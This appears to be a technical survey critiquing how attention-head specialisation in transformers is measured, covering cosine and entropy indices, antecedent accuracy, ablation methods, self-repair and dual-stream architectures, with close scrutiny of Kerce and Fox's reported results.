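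Kerce and Fox's sharpening test multiplies scores in this way. Quadrupling them raised the dense baseline's loss from 1.80 to 1.98, so the model still worked. Computing the index for this model at each multiplier would show how much the index changes when the weights stay the same, but Kerce and Fox don't report this.

Averaging attention patterns over texts before comparing heads can also hide differences between them. Suppose one head attends to the first token in text A and the second token in text B, and another head does the reverse. The heads attend to different tokens in each text, but both have an average pattern of (0.5, 0.5), so the index is 0. This is especially likely to affect heads that attend to words based on meaning, because the positions of those words vary between texts.

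Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoid the problem by computing the cosine for each prompt and then averaging. They found that the middle layers of ordinary GPT-like models had the heads most distinct from their neighbours, so distinct heads don't show that a model has an architectural constraint. When they used the same cosine to match heads between training runs, the similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. A comparison of two architectures therefore needs to use the same texts for both.

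The index also gives high scores to heads that attend by position. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes most heads in Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary open model, as attending mainly to the first token or along the diagonal of the attention map, whatever the input. On a text of $T$ tokens, the cosine between a pure first-token head and a pure current-token head is $1/T$, because their patterns coincide only at the first position. With 512 tokens, the index is 0.998. The paper suggests that both patterns may be places to put unneeded attention. If so, two heads that contribute almost nothing would score almost perfectly for specialisation.

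### How concentrated the attention is

The entropy of a head's attention at position $i$ is

$$\mathcal{H}_i=-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when all the attention weight is on one token and $\ln n$ when the weight is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In the example above, it falls from 1.28 to 0.73, which is equivalent to going from even attention over 3.6 tokens to even attention over 2.1.

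Both heads in the example have the same entropy at every step, even though they prefer different tokens. Six copies of one sharply focused head would also have a low average entropy. Entropy measures how focused attention is, so it can't show whether heads have different functions. A head can have a specific function without focused attention, as with the bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues found, which attends equally to all preceding tokens.

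Entropy also depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. The maximum is 0.69 at the second token and 6.2 at the 512th. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens. However, it averages the attention of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which would be a bad choice for studying specialisation. If four heads each attend to a single, different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 1.39, the same as if every head attended equally to all four tokens.

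Low entropy can also come from an attention sink, a token (often the first) that attracts a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Page-EntroKV* (2026), which uses a related form of entropy to decide what a model should keep in memory, warns that a sink head "masquerades as a sharp retrieval head". It leaves out the sink tokens and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. A head with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17. Leaving out the first token makes the remaining weights equal and raises the entropy to 1.10, the highest possible for three tokens.

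### More heads, higher scores

Kerce and Fox used the index and entropy together in an experiment on the number of heads. They trained models with Kronecker mixing in attention and dense feed-forward blocks, and kept the total width at 512.

| Heads | Width per head | Validation loss | Index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| 6 | about 85 | 2.84 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
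| 12 | about 43 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

Going from 4 to 16 heads doubles the index and lowers the loss by 2%. Kerce and Fox conclude that a model can have both interpretability and capacity when constraints route computation through independent heads.

The table can't support the claim about constraints, because every model in it has the same kind of constraint. Dense models with 4 to 16 heads might show the same rise. Each head also becomes narrower as the number of heads grows, and narrower heads may be more specialised in any architecture, as Gao and colleagues' anecdotal observation suggests.

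The constraint does change across the table, but in the wrong direction for this argument. A Kronecker map has 16 adjustable weights with 4 heads and 256 with 16 heads, and 16 narrow heads can reproduce any mixing that 4 wide heads can. (With one dimension per head, a Kronecker map would simply be a dense one.) **The index therefore rises as the restriction on mixing gets looser.**

Entropy falls at every step, so some of the rise in the index could also come from attention getting sharper without any change in what each head prefers, as in the worked example. If the entropies are in natural-log units, the average head goes from attending to the equivalent of about 25 tokens to about 8. One way to check would be to rescale the attention scores until all the models have the same entropy and recompute the index.

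Finally, Kerce and Fox do not report how much the loss varies across seeds. This is a concern because the six-head model has a loss of 2.84 in this table, while a model with the same number of heads, mixing, vocabulary and passes through the data has a loss of 2.48 in their comparison of mixing strategies. That unexplained gap is six times the range of losses in this table. The stated width of 512 cannot be exactly right either, since it does not divide evenly by 6 or 12 heads.

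### Whether a head finds the right token

A more direct approach is to choose a job and check whether a head does it. For pronouns, the researcher marks the word each pronoun refers to and counts how often it is the token the head attends to most:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{cases in which the right token has the largest weight}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Multiplying a head's scores by a positive constant doesn't change which token scores highest, so sharpening alone doesn't affect this measure. The measure also works when the relevant word appears in different positions in different texts, because the researcher marks the correct token in each text.

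This kind of measure covers only the job the researcher thought of. The result also depends on how the heads' scores are combined. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies BERT-type models, which predict missing words, and measures how well heads follow grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its object. It takes the best head for each relation and combines the accuracies into one score. A high score means that each relation has a head that follows it. But the score could be just as high if one head were the best for several relations, or if five heads all followed the same one.

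Kerce and Fox's main evidence for specialisation is an accuracy score of this kind. They report that head 3 in layer 4 (both numbered from 0) of the independent-attention model finds the right antecedent in 48.3% of cases, while heads in the dense baseline score 25% to 30%. Their companion study reports the same 48.3% for the same head but describes a narrower model trained on different text, so it is unclear which model the number belongs to.

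The companion study also reports that the best head in a standard transformer scores 46.9%, so there is almost no difference between the two best heads. It gives the test set size as 29 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 29 gives 46.9%. All the scores in its table would fit a test set of 145 cases, and the two best heads would then differ by two cases.

Kerce and Fox emphasise a much larger gap, between the five best heads in the constrained model, which average 45%, and the heads at the same positions in the standard model, which average 9%. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in another. Choosing the positions where one model does best also biases the comparison in that model's favour. Starting from the standard model's best heads would probably favour the standard model.

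The good heads in the constrained model cluster in layers 3 and 4, while the standard model's two best heads are in layers 1 and 3. A researcher might find it convenient to have them close together, but with only one run of each model, the difference in location could be luck.

The constrained model also has more heads that are fairly good at finding antecedents, with 12 of its 36 scoring above 30%, compared with 7 in the standard model. Kerce and Fox count this in its favour. But specialisation is supposed to mean that heads do different jobs, and these 12 could equally be duplicating each other.

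### Whether word order matters

A head can find the right antecedent without using meaning. If a sentence mentions two things, and the right one comes last half of the time, a head that always attends to the nearer noun will be right in half of the cases. The best scores above are close to that. (They are still well above what a head would get by picking any earlier token at random.)

To separate meaning from position, Kerce and Fox use pairs of sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it". They take "key" as the right answer in both. Their position-dependence score is the difference between a head's average attention to the right word when it comes last and when it comes first:

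$$\text{PDS}=\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha^{(k)}_{\text{last}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha^{(k)}_{\text{first}}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of pairs and $\alpha$ is the weight from the pronoun to the right word. If a head gives "key" an average weight of 0.4 when it comes last and 0.1 when it comes first, its score is 0.3.

A high score shows that the order of the words affects the head's attention. A low score might mean that the head attends to the right word wherever it is, or that it attends to the full stop instead of either noun. A head that attends more to the nearer noun in half of the pairs and more to the farther noun in the other half can also score low, because the formula averages before taking the absolute value.

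The abstract of the companion study gives maximum scores of 0.276 for the constrained model and 0.058 for the standard transformer. Kerce and Fox interpret this as evidence that the constrained model keeps information about position separate, while the standard model mixes it with other information. But both maxima cover only layer 5, the last of the six layers. The study's heatmap of all 36 heads shows a score of 0.19 in layer 1 of the standard model. Over the whole network, the ratio between the maxima is therefore about 1.5, not almost 5.

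The two models' averages are also closer in the heatmap than in Kerce and Fox's table. The table gives 0.061 for the constrained model and 0.032 for the standard one, but averaging the heatmap's cells gives 0.042 and 0.029. The remaining difference is where the highest-scoring heads are located. The constrained model has five of its seven in the last two layers, while the standard model has one of its three there.

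The heatmap also complicates the explanation based on meaning. Kerce and Fox describe head 3 in layer 4, the constrained model's best pronoun head, as independent of position, but it scores 0.23, the second-highest value in the model and three times their threshold for a "recency head". The standard model's best pronoun head also has that model's highest score. The score may partly reflect how much a head attends to the nouns at all, since a head that gives them little attention has little room to change.

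The description has some basis, because a head can prefer the right word in both orders and still attend to it more strongly in one of them. In one pair, this head gave "key" a weight of 0.303 in one order and 0.409 in the other. Kerce and Fox separately measure stability, meaning whether a head keeps the same target when the nouns swap places. In three pairs, three to six heads did so in the constrained model, compared with one in the standard model.

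The reported average stability is 42% for the constrained model and 19% for the standard model, but these percentages are not out of all 36 heads. The constrained model's 50% is 6 of 12 heads, and the standard model's 25% must be 1 of 4. The raw counts are easier to compare and still favour the constrained model, though three sentence pairs are a very small sample.

### How precisely training sets a head's weights

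Attention scores show only the behaviour a researcher thought to look for. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a head's weights instead. They make small random changes to one head's weights, keep the rest of the model fixed, and see how much the loss rises. Their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(u,v)]-\ell(u,v^*)\big)$$

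where $v^*$ is the head's trained weights, $v$ is a changed version, $u$ is all the other weights and $\ell$ is the loss. The constant $n\beta$ was about 30 in their experiments, so changes that raise the loss by 0.2 on average give a coefficient of 6. The changes aren't completely random, since the sampling method pulls the weights back towards low loss and towards where they started.

The coefficient measures how many extra bits of precision the weights need when the allowed excess loss is halved. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and excess loss $w^2$. To keep the excess below $t$, the weight has to stay within $\sqrt t$ of zero. Halving $t$ shrinks that range by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which takes half a bit of extra precision, so the coefficient is ½. A weight that doesn't affect the loss needs no precision and adds nothing to the coefficient. To a first approximation, a head with a low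 coefficient therefore has a function that takes little information to specify.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with 16 heads and no feed-forward blocks. In the second layer, heads that follow simple rules, such as continuing repeated text or closing brackets, tended to have low coefficients, while heads that memorise many common phrases had higher ones.

The word "refined" in the title refers to choosing which weights to change and which data to measure the loss on. The choice of data is useful for studying specialisation. Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When the researchers ablated each head and looked at which predictions got worse, they found that this head mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. An analyst who only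 checked whether each head attends to the right token for induction could easily have missed this difference.

But the coefficient measures complexity, and heads that do different jobs can be equally complex, as these two were on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates but not the exact values. They also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without following the coefficients through training, so someone with only a finished model would learn less.

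The estimate also depends heavily on the sampling method's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) changed only the setting that keeps samples close to the trained weights, and the estimate for the same model shifted systematically. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler can give plausible but inaccurate results, and recommends a variant whose failures are visible.

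Comparing architectures is harder still. In theory, the coefficient cannot exceed half the number of weights, so a narrow head has a lower maximum than a wide one. In a Kronecker model, the value map is a small table that all heads share, so it is not obvious which weights belong to which head. Kerce and Fox cite Wang and colleagues' method but report no coefficients for their own models. One way to avoid some of these problems is to compare each head's coefficient on different kinds of text within one model, and then check whether the heads differ more in the constrained model.

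### What a head attends to and what it does

All the scores based on attention patterns leave out what the head copies. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on a token with a value of 0 and 10% on a token with a value of 5. Its output is 0.5, all from the token with 10% of the attention.

Trained heads similarly use attention sinks to write almost nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend somewhere. If it attends to a token whose value is close to zero, its output is also close to zero. In the paper's experiments, a single-layer head trained to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce all the others learned this solution in every run tested.

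Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They made two main arguments:

- **Attention often disagrees with other measures of importance.** On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement.
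- **Very different attention can give the same answer.** In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first argument convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. And finding another set of weights that gives the same answer shows only that other explanations are possible.

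They also found that some of the tasks were bad tests. On a news classification task, forcing the network to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network doesn't need attention to do a task, changing the attention should have little effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to attend differently. So the original weights contained information about which words matter. But on one medical task, the alternative weights did just as well.

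The dispute is still open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong and that one can isolate the part of attention that has a causal role in the prediction. Their argument defends a processed version of attention, and raw weights may still mislead.

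One of Jain and Wallace's results gives some support to the dual-stream design. Their recurrent networks mix information between words before applying attention, so moving attention from one word to another may not change much. When they used an encoder that keeps the words separate, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The frozen variant of the dual-stream transformer should benefit in the same way, because its heads copy only from the original tokens. However, a model with dense mixing and a frozen token stream would benefit too, so the result doesn't support keeping the heads apart.

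An alternative is to compare the heads' outputs. *HydraHead* (2026) does this for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary language model with 16 heads per layer, and finds that in most layers at least one pair of heads has outputs nearly at right angles. This is easy to satisfy, since each layer has 120 pairs, and randomly grouped channels would be a useful comparison. The result does show that heads in an unconstrained model aren't all copies of each other.

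The same measure would not be a useful test of specialisation in a dual-stream model with independent mixing. Each head writes only to its own slice of the stream, so the outputs of any two heads are at right angles even if both heads do the same job. *HydraHead* also translates each head's output into the next words it favours, and comparing those words would be a fairer test.

Neither kind of comparison shows whether the model needs a head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes ablation experiments in which some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with hard-to-read patterns were critical.

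## Testing specialisation by switching heads off

Ablating a head (removing or replacing its output) tests whether the model depends on that head. If removing one head damages one task and removing another damages a different task, that is much better evidence of specialisation than a pair of attention plots. But the size of the damage also depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with and on how the rest of the network responds.

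### Three ways to remove a head

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another text. Suppose a head writes 5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 3 when it is singular. Only the difference between the two values carries information about the subject, but later layers have been trained on values close to their average, 4.

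Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They pair each text with a partner that differs only in the property of interest. If a component has the value $a$ on the text and $a'$ on the partner, replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information, and −1 replaces the component's value with the partner's. For the plural sentence, $a$ is 5, $a'$ is 3 and $m$ is 4.

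| Ablation | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resampling | 5 or 3 | 1 or −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Here, zero ablation removes the information but also pushes the value four times as far from the midpoint as a real singular sentence would. If the head's two values were 4.2 and 3.8, it would push the value twenty times as far, a dose of −20. The same method therefore disturbs some texts much more than others, and the researcher doesn't choose how much. Ahmad and colleagues mostly study single neurons, but heads have the same problem, even though each head writes many numbers at once.

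Zero ablation also tends to distort the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most. The remaining outputs grew on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct next token even though the head had been helping to predict it. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason. Resampling is noisier because the result varies with the replacement text, so each prompt needs several replacements.

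### Two heads and two tasks

Ablating each head in turn and scoring the model on every task gives a table with a row for each head and a column for each task. The numbers below are invented, and random guessing would score 50% on both tasks.

| | Pronouns | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| No head removed | 90% | 80% |
| Head A removed | 70% | 79% |
| Head B removed | 89% | 56% |

This is a double dissociation, in which removing head A harms only the first task and removing head B harms only the second. In practice, "only" means that any other harm is too small to distinguish from noise. Both results are needed because, if the table had only the row for head A, pronouns might just be the more fragile task, which suffers first from any damage, and the row for head B rules that out.

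The two tasks start from different scores, so it helps to divide each loss by the amount the intact model scores above chance:

$$\text{harm}_{h,t}=\frac{s_t-s_{t,h}}{s_t-c_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the intact score on task $t$, $s_{t,h}$ is the score without head $h$, and $c_t$ is the chance score. Removing head A reduces the model's ability by 50% on pronouns and 3% on brackets. Removing head B reduces it by about 3% on pronouns and 80% on brackets.

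Ordinary models can come close to this pattern, at least for groups of heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of copying head in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. To find heads that copy single tokens, they transplanted each head's output from a text with a repeated random sequence into a text without the repetition, and checked whether the next token of the sequence became more likely. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words that span several tokens and checked whether the token after next became more likely. A head that makes that later token more likely is probably copying the whole word.

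They then mean-ablated the top heads from each ranking and tested the models on lists of ten items, a different task from the one they had used to choose the heads. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads impaired the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the word-copying heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not nonsense copying. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear. None of these models has a constraint that separates its heads, so a constrained model would have to show a clearer double dissociation than its dense baseline to provide evidence that the constraint helps.

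Llama-2-7b could still copy ordinary English words with either group of heads switched off, because each group can do it alone. Someone who tested only that task would have concluded that neither group matters.

Two ablations can also lower the same accuracy score by causing different errors, so accuracy alone can miss a dissociation. In *Translation Heads* (2026), Gemma-3-12B translated from English to French with 1% of its heads removed. It mixed French with English and other languages when the removed heads were "language heads", but wrote in French and left out parts of the meaning when they were "translation heads".

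### When other parts make up for the loss

A head can be important and still have a small ablation effect because other components make up for its absence, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Often a later attention layer then contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout, a popular explanation for self-repair, cannot account for this result.

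Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They compare a head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score of the correct next token, with the change in that score after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit (a score that the model converts into a probability) and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

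Part of this repair comes from normalisation and needs no backup from other components. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.50. Removing the head leaves 14.50, but it also shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies what remains by 2%. The score becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

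Self-repair makes a small ablation effect ambiguous. Suppose head A supplies an answer, head B supplies it only when A doesn't, and head C never does. Removing any one of the three changes nothing. Once A is gone, the model loses the answer if B is also removed, but not if C is. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that in some cases like this, a head's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model cannot distinguish a backup from an unused head. They ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their ablation effect grows.

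Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with the earlier sentences about John and Mary. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The new ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether any similar damage would reveal the same backups, they removed other sets of three heads that did about as much harm at a similar depth. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across 12 tests on other groups of heads, the correlation between the ranking and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

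Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on when the main one is ablated. In four models judging whether statements are true, they varied the strength of the signal from a few neurons that carry the verdict and measured how much other components contributed. The contribution changed linearly with the signal for 68 of the 81 components they tested, and for 52 of those it rose as the signal weakened. They conclude that these components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, although seven heads in GPT-2 small fit the same pattern. The distinction matters little for measuring specialisation, because ablating heads individually understates the main head's importance under either explanation.

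Repair can also make a head look more specialised than it is. If head A does two jobs and another head backs it up on only one of them, removing A harms only the other job. With a constraint that blocked the backup, removing A would harm both jobs, so heads would look less specialised even though their jobs hadn't changed. The constraint could instead make every ablation effect larger, which someone might mistake for greater specialisation.

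The amount of repair also differs between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve names from six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where the missing heads would have contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead. This was fairer than removing the same number of heads from each model, because the top ten heads contributed different amounts in different models. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 in the 410-million-parameter model, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

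### A prediction loss at every layer

Kerce set out to make ablation effects more visible by changing the training loss. Two models share an architecture with six layers, six gated heads per layer and a frozen token stream. The control learns only from the final prediction. The other model also predicts the next token after each earlier layer, and adds those losses to the final one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}+0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_\ell$$

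Together, the extra losses have a quarter of the weight of the final loss. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. "Entity" heads are supposed to track names and things, and "anchor" heads attend to grammatical landmarks. The Winograd cases are pronoun puzzles that require some knowledge of the world.

| Task | Cases | Heads removed | With extra losses | Control | Ratio |
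|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce summarises this as effects 5 to 23 times larger. The 23 comes from dividing 1.15 by 0.05, but the 95% confidence intervals for both numbers include zero, running from −0.38% to 3.12% for the model with extra losses and from −0.12% to 0.23% for the control. Because the denominator could be zero, the size of the ratio is not meaningful. Both averages are also positive, so if the heads had any effect, they made the answers slightly worse.

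The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence that the extra losses had an effect. The standard deviation across cases was 6.32% with the extra losses and 0.63% without, so removing these heads disturbed individual predictions much more in the model trained with them. Kerce interprets this as modularity that self-repair would otherwise hide, but the heads in that model could also just write larger outputs. A larger disturbance also doesn't show that different heads do different jobs.

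The capitalisation effect is based on eight cases, and its size is uncertain. It is 11.4% in the table but 2.7% in a heatmap of the same experiment. For the control, the figures are 2.1% and 0.7%. The mismatch probably doesn't come from mixing relative falls with falls in percentage points, because Kerce defines every effect as a difference in probability, and the table and heatmap agree on the other two tasks.

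The heatmap also includes combinations that the table leaves out. Removing the entity heads lowered the score on gender by 0.2% in the model with extra losses and by 3.3% in the control. The 3.3% drop is the largest effect in the heatmap, and it counts against Kerce's conclusion. The control's entity heads affect gender much more than capitalisation (3.3% against 0.7%). Kerce describes the control's pattern as smeared, but this difference is as lopsided as many results that researchers would call specialisation. The heads may have a different function in the control, because Kerce uses the same head positions in both models although the numbering of heads is arbitrary. A double dissociation would also require a figure for the effect of removing the anchor heads on capitalisation. Kerce writes that this effect is minimal, but the heatmap doesn't include it.

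Self-repair by other heads is unlikely to explain the control's small effects. The removed heads are in the last layer, so only the last feed-forward block and the final normalisation could respond to their absence. Heads that do the same job in parallel would also make the effects small, but that is duplication rather than self-repair, since it doesn't require any response to the ablation.

Even if the ratios were solid, they wouldn't support an architectural constraint. Kerce writes that "the key finding is architectural", but the two models differ only in their loss. **The experiment therefore tests a training method, not an architecture.**

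### Silencing the recency heads

Kerce and Fox compared architectures by silencing each model's "recency heads", the ones whose attention to the right word depends strongly on word order, and checking whether the model still preferred the word that makes sense. In the earlier sentences about a key and a box, this preference is the attention from "it" to "key" minus the attention from "it" to "box". They averaged the preference over 58 prompts and reported the change as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages before and after silencing, divided by the standard deviation. They interpret a value closer to zero as a sign that the model better separates position from meaning.

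| Model | Heads silenced | Cohen's $d$ | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA (separate heads in attention) | 7 | −0.158 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | −0.298 | chart only | chart only |
| CFM (separate heads throughout) | 5 | −0.672 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 |

With heads switched off, the LFA lost 86% of its preference for the sensible word, and the CFM lost 66%. The CFM's remaining preference was still higher than the intact LFA's. Kerce and Fox nevertheless conclude that meaning survives in the LFA and suffers catastrophic damage in the CFM.

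The standardised effect is small because the LFA had so little preference to lose. Dividing the fall of 0.0050 by 0.158 gives a standard deviation of about 0.032. Had the preference disappeared completely, $d$ would have been only about −0.18. The reported −0.158 is therefore close to total loss. In the CFM, the same calculation gives about −1.0 for total loss. **A small standardised effect does not show that the model's sense of meaning survived.**

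The CFM is also a problem for the general argument. If separation protected meaning from damage elsewhere, the CFM should have come out best, because it is the most strictly separated of the three models. Instead, it came out worst by Kerce and Fox's own measure. They regard it as over-constrained, which may be right, but that would mean separation alone doesn't produce the benefit.

The location of the heads also matters, because silencing a head can change attention only in later layers. Most of the LFA's recency heads are in the last two layers, so silencing them could generally affect fewer layers than in the standard transformer. The LFA's seven recency heads also include its best pronoun head, so it is hard to describe the experiment as removing position and leaving meaning alone.

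Kerce and Fox also tried silencing only the most position-dependent head in each model, which is fairer in one respect. The preference rose by about 0.002 in the LFA and fell by about 0.008 in the standard transformer. The fall is unsurprising, because the head silenced in the standard transformer is also its best pronoun head. The head silenced in the LFA is in the last layer, so silencing it cannot change any attention weight, yet the preference still changed. Presumably the calculation sets a silenced head's own attention to zero or leaves it out of the average. If so, part of every result in this experiment comes from that calculation, not from how the rest of the model responded.

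### Comparing two models fairly

Both experiments would give clearer answers if they were repeated with the relevant heads identified separately in each model, using different texts from those in the final test, and the same number then removed from each. Removing the same number of heads can still damage one model more than the other, so it would be better still to also compare the models at equal direct losses, as Gupta and colleagues did.

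Each result needs a comparison with random heads from the same layers, because removing any heads may do some harm. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) compares the chosen heads with an equal number of random ones, and also tests heads linked to one function on another function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a more closely matched control. It studies heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words, and compares them with heads in the same layer whose attention to the clarifying words didn't grow as the model improved. Kerce and Fox included random heads, but they show the result only in a chart. With 36 heads and several tasks, some large effects will appear by chance, so the analysis needs a correction for the number of tests.

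Researchers should report effects in both absolute and relative terms. A fall in the probability of the right answer from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point but halves the probability, while a fall from 60% to 50% is ten points but only a sixth of the original. The intact model must also score well above chance, or above zero for a preference score. Otherwise its score has almost no room to fall, and a researcher can easily conclude by mistake that the model is resilient to losing heads.

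Finally, the researcher has to separate a change in the heads' jobs from a change in self-repair. One way is to run each ablation twice, once normally and once with the other heads frozen at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. If the constrained model shows a clearer double dissociation than its dense baseline in both versions, its heads probably do more distinct jobs. If the difference appears only when the other heads can respond, the constraint may have changed self-repair rather than the division of labour. Freezing also blocks a head's legitimate effects through later heads, so neither version is sufficient alone.

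## How heads specialise in ordinary training, and how much repeats between runs

Attention heads specialise a good deal in ordinary training, and the amount can differ greatly between two runs of the same model. Specialisation therefore counts as an effect of a constraint only if ordinary training would not have produced it.

### Specialists in early transformers

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined BERT's 144 heads. Some heads found the direct object of a verb, or the object of a preposition, with over 75% accuracy, although BERT's training text had no grammatical labels. No single head did well at many grammatical relations. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that track one type of relation, but none that could parse whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.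 *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this early work, mentions a suggestion that even one relation, such as verb and object, may depend on several heads together.

Many other heads seemed unnecessary. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) cites two 2019 studies, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, as evidence that researchers can remove a substantial fraction of heads with little effect on performance.

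Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed models through training and saw induction heads, which continue repeated text, form abruptly. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that an induction head always works together with a previous-token head. If a text contains "Harry Potter", the previous-token head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head can find that position. The copied information affects where the induction head attends, not what it copies. Even the strictest dual-stream model would allow this pairing, because its queries and keys read every head's slice.

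### A task that two heads have to share

*Attention Head Specialization*, a November 2026 paper by Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, offers a theory of why heads separate, based on a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the network has to output that token. The network is a single layer of $H$ heads:

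$$a_{h\ell}=\frac{e^{\,k_h\cdot x_\ell/\sqrt D}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,k_h\cdot x_j/\sqrt D}},\qquad \text{output}=\frac1H\sum_{h}\sum_{\ell}a_{h\ell}\,x_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is token $\ell$, $a_{h\ell}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives it, and $k_h$ is the direction the head responds to. Each head learns only $k_h$ and copies tokens unchanged, and the output is the plain average over heads. Training minimises the squared error on $N$ sequences plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.

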